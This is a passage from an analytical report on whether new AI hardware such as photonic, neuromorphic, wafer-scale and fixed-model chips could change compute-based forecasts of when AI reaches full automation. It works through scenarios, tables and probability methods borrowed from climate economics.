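These results show that photonic processors can do the right kinds of calculation and that small-scale training is possible, but not that the processors can run a large model cheaply. Moving data with light is much closer to practical use, and Google already connects some of its AI chips with optical links.

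### Designs further from today's chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons, which send each other short pulses, or spikes. A circuit uses energy mainly when it spikes, and each neuron's memory sits beside it, so the chip saves energy and moves less data. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, had a million artificial neurons and used about 65 milliwatts. But *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the advantage shrinks when neurons spike more often. Training is also difficult, because a spike is all or nothing and gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly. Patel and Singh conclude that neither neuromorphic nor photonic computing is ready for production use with the largest models.

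Thermodynamic, or probabilistic, chips use electrical noise to draw random samples, which ordinary chips need many arithmetic steps to simulate. Thermodynamic chips could train and run models designed around sampling, but they would help little with today's language models, which make one random choice per token after a great deal of matrix multiplication.

Superconducting circuits need very little energy to switch, but they work only close to absolute zero. Removing one joule of heat at 4 kelvin takes at least 74 joules at room temperature, and real refrigerators need several times more. Reversible logic saves energy by not erasing information, since erasing a bit always releases some heat. It could in principle beat the energy limit for ordinary chips, though it usually has to run slowly to do so. Both technologies can do ordinary digital arithmetic, so in principle both could train models.

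Patel and Singh's review doesn't cover thermodynamic, superconducting or reversible hardware. A forecaster should see one of these machines run a language model, with measured speed and cost, before giving it more than a small probability this decade. Saving energy alone would also do little for H.

### Why large gains shrink

New hardware usually speeds up only part of a job. If it makes a share p of the original running time s times faster, then

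overall speed-up = 1/[(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose matrix multiplication takes 70% of a job's running time and becomes 100 times faster. The job then takes 0.3 + 0.007 = 0.307 of its original time, so the system is about 3.3 times faster. If converting signals adds another 10% of the original time, the speedup falls to about 2.5 times.

| Share of time accelerated | Gain if that share becomes 100 times faster | Gain if it takes no time at all |
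|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 70% | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 90% | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 50-fold | 100-fold |

*WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of shrinkage on Cerebras's previous wafer, the WSE-2. Multiplying a large matrix by a vector, the main operation when a model generates text, was up to 606 times faster and 22 times more energy-efficient than on Nvidia's A100 GPU. Running a whole language model was only 32 to 39 times faster and 1.4 to 1.7 times more energy-efficient. A wafer has more than 50 times the area of a GPU, so even the 39-fold speed-up isn't a gain per unit of silicon.

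Part of the loss came from the wafer's small local memories, which forced the cores to work in stages and left many of them idle. Another part came from the models' narrow layers, which suit GPUs, an example of the hardware lottery. When He and colleagues multiplied two large matrices, a task closer to training, the wafer was about 8 times faster than the GPU but used three to four times as much energy.

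Analog and photonic hardware also lose some of their advantage to other parts of the system:

- **Precision.** Patel and Singh note that in models with more than about 7 billion parameters, a few internal values are often around 100 times larger than the rest. The photonic processor's 7.3 bits distinguish about 160 levels. If those levels have to cover the largest values, only one or two are left for typical ones, so engineers have to handle the large values separately.
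- **Memory bandwidth.** Writing text for one user takes one weight for every two operations. At 262 trillion operations a second, a photonic chip would need about 131 terabytes of 8-bit weights each second, 18 times what the memory of Google's TPU v7 supplies.
- **Partial use.** *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* warns that if only part of a model fits on the analog arrays, digital circuits and signal conversion can still dominate the energy bill.

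The choice of baseline can also exaggerate a gain. In a simulation in *MLSYSIM* (2026), one WSE-3 wafer matches about 15,000 H100 GPUs when the wafer generates about 41,700 tokens at a time and the GPUs generate one. When both generate one token at a time, the wafer is 14 times slower than five GPUs.

### What peak FLOP/s leaves out

Forecasters usually calculate H from peak FLOP/s, the speed a chip could reach if it never waited for data. Epoch AI takes these speeds from manufacturers' datasheets. Real training runs often reach only 35% to 50% of the peak. This shortfall doesn't distort the trend much if it is similar for all chips, but it varies more as chip designs diverge.

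The WSE-3's advertised peak is 125 petaFLOP/s, about three times that of 20 H200s if both figures assume that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. But peak speed doesn't predict how they compare at processing prompts or generating text. The WSE-3 processes prompts far more slowly than the 20 GPUs, but for some models and settings it generates many times more text in the same time.

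For a chip with built-in weights, the measure is even more misleading. A model needs about two operations per parameter to generate a token, so the HC1, at 17,000 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model, performs only about 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is worse than an H100, even though the HC1 generates text for one user roughly 50 times faster than H200s did in the *MeshRT* tests with a slightly larger model.

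A better measure would be the cost of a fixed job, such as training a model to a given level of performance or writing a million tokens at a given speed. Forecasters could also track each type of chip separately, along with its main constraint, which might be manufacturing capacity for wafers and precision for analog chips. But measuring whole jobs makes hardware and software gains hard to separate. New software alone raised the wafer's peak output by 6 to 56 times in the *MeshRT* tests. A modeller who counted that as a gain in H would have to leave it out of S.

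Peak FLOP/s remains a reasonable measure for training over the next few years, because most developers will probably still train on GPUs or similar chips. But it is already a poor measure of how many copies of an AI system the world can run.

| Hardware | Does FLOP/s still work as a measure? | Likely effect on price data |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer-scale and SRAM-based | Partly, because memory speed matters as much | Ordinary progress, with the gain in speed mostly invisible |
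| One model built in | No | Much cheaper inference, with no change in the price of training |
| Analog and photonic | Only after adjusting for precision | A possible break in the trend, if whole systems become cheaper |
| Neuromorphic and thermodynamic | No | No clear effect until someone compares costs on the same task |
| Superconducting and reversible | Yes | Little change at first, then possibly progress beyond the CMOS ceiling |

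### Why GPUs persist

Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in about 80% of AI chip revenue. Software is a large part of the reason. AMD's MI300X is advertised as faster than the H100, at 1,307 trillion operations a second, but in independent tests it reached only about 620 and was slower than the H100. Patel and Singh blame AMD's less mature software. The problem is worse for less familiar designs. On the wafer, *WaferLLM* ran whole models several hundred times faster than a system written for GPU-style memory.

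GPU makers also have the factories, memory suppliers and customers. Cerebras expects less than $1 billion in revenue in 2026, while four large technology companies planned about $725 billion in capital expenditure for that year. CNA reported that Cerebras lacked the capacity for a broad launch of a faster service that OpenAI had previewed in August.

GPUs are also flexible, so a company that buys one can run next year's model on it even if its design changes. AMD expects GPUs to keep most of the market for this reason, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan 48 kat daha hızlı! AMD, yapay zeka modellerini silikona taşıyor*, and it plans to sell Taalas's technology alongside them. Nvidia made a similar move when it paid a reported $20 billion to license Groq's technology. Specialised hardware may spread without displacing GPU makers if they keep absorbing their rivals.

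The best reply is that AI spending is now large enough to pay for hardware that does only one job. The $184 million that Liu and colleagues estimate for their first set of chips is about 1.4% of the $13 billion a year that OpenAI was spending on compute in mid-2025. Each change of weights would cost another $44 million. A larger model would need more masks, but even at ten times the cost, the chips would be worth buying if they saved a few billion dollars a year on inference. Chips that keep everything in SRAM also avoid the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which Patel and Singh expect to last until at least the end of 2027.

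Large buyers already act on this reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems* reports that OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of Cerebras's computing capacity for more than $10 billion. Amazon built a cluster of roughly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips to train and serve Anthropic's models. AI systems that write good code could also weaken GPUs' software advantage by making programs cheaper to adapt to a new chip.

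This reply is convincing for specialised digital chips, which existing fabs can make, but much weaker for photonic and analog computing. More money can fund masks and software there too, but it doesn't guarantee that engineers will find efficient ways to convert signals or keep calculations precise enough.

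## Adding a hardware shift to the forecast

No alternative to GPUs has yet made training much cheaper, but a forecast that runs into the 2030s should allow for one that does. A modeller can add such a hardware shift in five steps:

1. Choose the size of the gain, k. This is how much more training a dollar buys on the new machine, counting the whole job and not only the calculations that the machine speeds up.
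2. Choose an arrival date or a yearly chance of arrival. The machine arrives when developers can order complete systems, which may be years after a laboratory demonstrates the device.
3. Choose how long developers take to replace their GPUs. Epoch AI's data show buyers moving most of their new spending to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in about a year, but existing fabs could make those.
4. Reduce k if algorithms written for GPUs run badly on the machine, and add any later recovery to the growth of S.
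5. Rerun the model with and without the shift. All other inputs should stay the same, including the random draws in a Monte Carlo analysis, so that only the shift can explain the difference.

Keeping k as a separate factor is best, so that effective compute is S × H × k × D. If a GATE user instead raised H a hundredfold, from 10^19 to 10^21, then in the model the jump would count as ordinary progress that had used up the easy ideas. The research equation would cut later growth in H by 30%, and the approach to the ceiling would halve the remaining growth. Neither reduction should apply to a machine that engineers have only just begun to improve.

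Some machines, such as chips with one model built in, make only inference cheaper. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a 100-fold increase in inference compute can substitute for a tenfold increase in training compute. A 100-fold fall in the cost of inference is therefore equivalent to at most a tenfold increase in training compute, and less if developers already use as much inference as is useful.

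### How far a gain moves the date

Suppose developers still have to cover a distance of L orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows by v OOMs a year. Without a shift, they need L/v years. A gain of k covers log10(k) of the distance, so they need

(L − log10(k))/v years

The difference between the two is

years saved = log10(k)/v

A tenfold hardware gain provides 1 OOM of effective compute, which saves more time when compute is growing slowly. It saves 0.8 years if effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, and 2.5 years if it grows by 0.4, the rate Davidson expects from human investment once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips.

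The saving also can't exceed the time between the machine's arrival and the originally forecast date. A gain that would otherwise save three years saves only one if the machine arrives a year before AI would have reached the requirement without it.

If growth changes over time, the right v depends on why it changes. When growth slows on a set date because budgets run out, a gain removes the last years of the wait, so v is the growth rate in those years. When growth speeds up because AI becomes more capable, a gain replaces the progress that would have come right after it, so v is the growth rate over that period. In Davidson's simulations, chips and algorithms together typically add about 0.2 OOMs a year when full automation is ten years away, and about 2.5 OOMs a year when it is one year away. If nothing else contributed, a tenfold gain would save about four and a half years ten years before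 full automation, and less than five months one year before.

### The worked model with a new machine

In the worked model, developers reached 10^33 effective FLOP after 7.0 years, an increase of 6.3 orders of magnitude. Effective compute grew by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year for the first three years, then by 0.67 a year once spending stopped growing.

Progress by year 4 totals 3.6 + 0.67 = 4.27 OOMs, which leaves 2.03. If a machine with a 100-fold gain replaces every GPU at that moment, it covers 2 more OOMs. The last 0.03 OOMs take 0.05 years, so the new date is 4.05 years away.

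If developers phase the gain in evenly over five years, it adds 0.4 OOMs a year. The remaining 2.03 OOMs then take 2.03/(0.67 + 0.4) = 1.9 years, and the date is 5.9 years away.

| Hardware shift | Years until AI reaches the requirement |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| 10-fold gain in year 4, all at once | 5.5 |
| 100-fold gain in year 4, all at once | 4.05 |
| 100-fold gain from year 4, with an equal share of the machines replaced each year for five years | 5.0 |
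| 100-fold gain from year 4, with an equal number of OOMs added each year for five years | 5.9 |
| Chips improve twice as fast (in OOMs) from year 4 | 6.4 |
| 100-fold gain in year 8 | 7.0 |

The two ways of spreading the gain over five years give dates almost a year apart. If developers replace a fifth of their machines in the first year, they have 21 times as much compute by the end of it, because each new machine does the work of 100 old ones. Adding an equal number of OOMs each year implies a much slower start, with new machines making up only 1.5% of the fleet after one year and 15% after three. For a gain this large, the date depends mainly on how quickly factories can supply the first few percent, and hardly at all on how long the old GPUs last.

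These dates assume that algorithms keep improving at 0.5 OOMs a year whatever happens to compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume instead that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, and calculate that it would adjust to a change in compute growth within months. In the worked model, growth in physical compute falls from 0.70 to 0.17 OOMs a year after year 3. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, total growth would be 0.29 OOMs a year and the date would be 12.3 years away. A 100-fold gain in year 4 would then bring the date forward by about seven years, and by more once the extra compute for experiments sped up algorithmic progress. New hardware therefore matters much more to the forecast if compute limits algorithmic progress.

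### When nobody knows the arrival date

A modeller who can't name a year can use a yearly chance of arrival, p. The chance that the machine arrives within n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 3%, the probability that the machine arrives within seven years is 1 − 0.97^7, or 19%. If the requirement is 10^37, the date is 13 years away and the probability that the machine arrives by then rises to 33%. The table assumes a 100-fold gain that reaches every machine at once.

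| Requirement (effective FLOP) | Date without a shift | Chance that the shift comes first | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2.8 years | 8% | 0.1 years |
| 10^33 | 7.0 years | 19% | 0.5 years |
| 10^37 | 13.0 years | 33% | 0.9 years |

A hardware shift matters more when timelines are long, because the new hardware has more time to arrive and growth is usually slower by then.

The average is a poor summary of these runs. With a requirement of 10^33, four runs in five still end in year 7.0, so the median doesn't change, but 12% end in year 4.05. A small chance of new hardware mostly makes very early dates more likely, and a forecast that gives only the median would leave that out.

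A constant 3% annual chance is also too high for a machine that still needs years of engineering. If the machine can't arrive in the first five years, its chance of arriving in time falls from 19% to 6% for the seven-year wait, but only from 33% to 22% for the 13-year wait.

### Why raising GATE's ceiling is not enough

In GATE, raising the ceiling on H to represent a new machine changes nothing at first, even though Epoch AI bases the default ceiling on current chip technology. The ceiling enters the model only through the multiplier that slows the growth of H. This multiplier is the share of the original distance to the ceiling (in OOMs) that remains, so it starts at 1 whatever the ceiling. After 2 OOMs of progress, from 10^18 to 10^20, it is 3/5 = 0.60 with the default ceiling of 10^23 and 5/7 = 0.71 with a ceiling of 10^25, the highest that Epoch AI allows. Those 2 OOMs take about 15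 years with the default ceiling if chips start out improving at the recent rate of 0.17 OOMs a year.

With this slowdown in the worked model, raising the ceiling a hundredfold would bring the date forward by only about three weeks, while a machine that delivers a 100-fold gain in year 4 would bring it forward by three years.

Other settings come closer to representing a breakthrough. Users can raise the starting value of H tenfold, to 10^19, but the gain applies from the beginning of 2025. Epoch AI also suggests simulating better chip manufacturing by making it cheaper to expand the stock of compute quickly. Lowering the exponent χ from 4 to 3, the lowest allowed value, makes it about 2.3 times cheaper to add 100% to the stock in a year. This change also takes effect immediately, and users cannot schedule a jump for a later year in GATE.

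A scheduled jump would create a different problem, because GATE's planner knows the future. If chips were set to become 100 times more cost-effective in 2030, it would probably buy very few in 2029. Real buyers wouldn't know the date, so they would keep buying GPUs. Epoch AI's uncertainty add-on doesn't solve this, because it makes the planner unsure only about how compute turns into automation.

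### Stalled chips, lost fabs and export controls

The same method works for a loss of compute. In that case k is below 1, so log10(k) is negative and the forecast date moves later. The table shows four breaks that begin in year 4 of the worked model.

| Break | Change in the model | Years until AI reaches the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Developers lose half their compute | One-off loss of 0.3 OOMs | 7.5 |
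| Export controls leave the leading developer with chips that offer a third of the performance per dollar | One-off loss of 0.48 OOMs | 7.7 |
| Chips stop becoming more cost-effective | Growth falls from 0.67 to 0.5 OOMs a year | 8.1 |
| War or disaster stops all chip production for three years | Growth falls to 0.37 OOMs a year, then recovers | 8.4 |

If production stops, developers keep the chips they have, but at GATE's depreciation rate of 30% a year the stock shrinks by 0.13 OOMs a year. Better algorithms still add 0.5 OOMs a year, so net growth is 0.37 OOMs a year. If algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the delay would be much longer.

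Export controls change the forecast date only if they affect the developer that would otherwise reach the milestone first. If they affect a developer that is behind, they widen its gap with the leader but don't change the leader's date. The table row also assumes that the developer's whole fleet consists of the weaker chips, but if it had already bought better ones, its fleet would take several years to reach that state.

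Modellers should check that the base forecast doesn't already include the break. The worked model assumes that spending stops growing after year 3, so adding the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues project for OpenAI would count much of it twice.

Losses can move the date further than gains of the same size. A 100-fold gain in year 6 makes the date only one year earlier, because AI would have reached the requirement in year 7 anyway, while a 100-fold loss in year 6 delays it by the full three years. If large gains and losses are equally likely, the average date moves later.

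### How other fields model breakthroughs

Climate economists have a similar problem, since cheap fusion power or large-scale carbon removal would transform their forecasts. In *The Geoengineering Put*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) treat both as Poisson events, which can happen at any moment with a certain yearly chance. That chance is at least 0.2% and rises with how much the inventor could earn, up to 25%. They set how steeply it rises so that the average wait is 40 years for fusion and 50 years for carbon removal, roughly in line with published assessments. A constant chance of 3% a year would imply an average wait of 33 years.

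Linking the chance to the reward makes sense for AI hardware too, because a machine that replaced GPUs would be worth far more now than ten years ago. Suppose the chance of such a machine arriving is 1% in the first year and rises by one percentage point each year. It then has a 25% chance of arriving within seven years and a 61% chance within 13. The rising chance makes hardware shifts matter even more when timelines are long. But fast progress in GPUs would reduce the reward for replacing them, much as Hartzmark and Shue find that cooling the planet artificially can lower carbon prices and so weaken the incentive to invent carbon removal.

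They also model a break in the other direction, in which a programme to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight suddenly stops and temperatures jump. They put the chance of this at 0.5% a year and make the damage grow with the amount of warming the programme had been offsetting. A modeller could treat the loss of chip factories the same way. At 0.5% a year, the chance of losing them within seven years would be only about 3%, but the damage would grow with the economy's dependence on AI.

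*A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2023) makes the chance of a green-energy breakthrough depend on the knowledge built up by past research. It also considers several possible sizes for the breakthrough, each with its own probability. For hardware, a modeller could similarly give k a 60% chance of being 3, a 30% chance of being 10 and a 10% chance of being 100, instead of choosing one value.

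Their planner doesn't fully trust these probabilities. It multiplies the chance of each outcome by

exp(−(gain in welfare)/ξ)

where a smaller ξ means more caution. If a breakthrough would improve welfare by exactly ξ, the planner treats it as 37% as likely as the original estimate, so a 3% chance becomes 1.1%. A government preparing for AGI might consider an early hardware breakthrough bad news, and the same caution would then raise 3% to about 8%. These adjusted numbers are meant for making decisions, so a forecaster shouldn't publish them as estimates of what will happen.

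Forecasters can estimate probabilities from past prices when a technology has a record of them. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modeled costs as a random walk with drift. Each year, costs change by an average percentage plus a random amount, and the random amounts are correlated over time. They fitted the model to 53 technologies and showed how to estimate the chance that one technology will outperform another by a given date.

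In a simplified version without the correlation, suppose a new chip starts 1 OOM less cost-effective than GPUs but improves by 0.27 OOMs a year, while GPUs improve by 0.17. If the gap also changes by a random amount each year, with a standard deviation of 0.15 OOMs, the new chip has a 22% chance of being ahead after seven years and a 71% chance after 13. This method works for specialised digital chips, which companies already sell. It can't be fitted to quantum and photonic computers because they have no record of prices for training language models.

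### Are the probabilities worth inventing?

Nobody can show that the chance of a hardware shift is 3% a year rather than 1% or 10%. A sceptic could reasonably say that putting an invented number into a formula produces an invented date that looks more precise than it is. Even Hartzmark and Shue's estimates, which they base on published assessments, fit those sources loosely. Their carbon-removal breakthrough removes 15 billion tonnes a year at no operating cost, while the experts they cite gave a median of 1.69 billion tonnes for 2050, at substantial cost. Hartzmark and Shue describe the arrival rates as poorly understood, and they vary the waiting times to test whether their conclusions hold.

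Leaving a hardware shift out of the forecast is also a guess, because it sets the chance of a shift to zero. Davidson left sudden jumps out of his simulation and then adjusted the results by eye. That adjustment also relies on an invented number, but one that is harder for others to check.

The forecast date is also not very sensitive to the assumed probability of a hardware shift. In the worked model, a 100-fold gain brings the average date forward by 0.2 years if the shift has a 1% chance of happening each year, and by 1.3 years if the chance is 10%. It can bring the date forward by at most 3.0 years, because growth of 0.67 OOMs a year would produce the same 2-OOM gain in that time. Uncertainty about the compute requirement affects the date far more.

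The sceptic is right to object to blended dates, which average runs with and without a hardware shift. If a forecaster reports only that new hardware moves the date from 7.0 to 6.5 years, readers can't see the two guesses behind the change, the chance of a shift and the size of the gain, and almost none of the runs give 6.5 years. Publishing the date without a shift, the dates with a few specific machines, and the range of probabilities separately is more useful.

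A 100-fold gain in H would need a chance of about 7% a year to move the average date by a full year. AI Impacts found only about one large, robust jump per thousand years of data in the trends it studied, or 0.1% a year. The chance of a 100-fold gain in H is probably well above that, because it would be a smaller jump than those, equal to about 12 years of progress at the recent rate, and companies now have far more money to spend on finding one. But no developer of an alternative to GPUs has shown results that would justify 7%.
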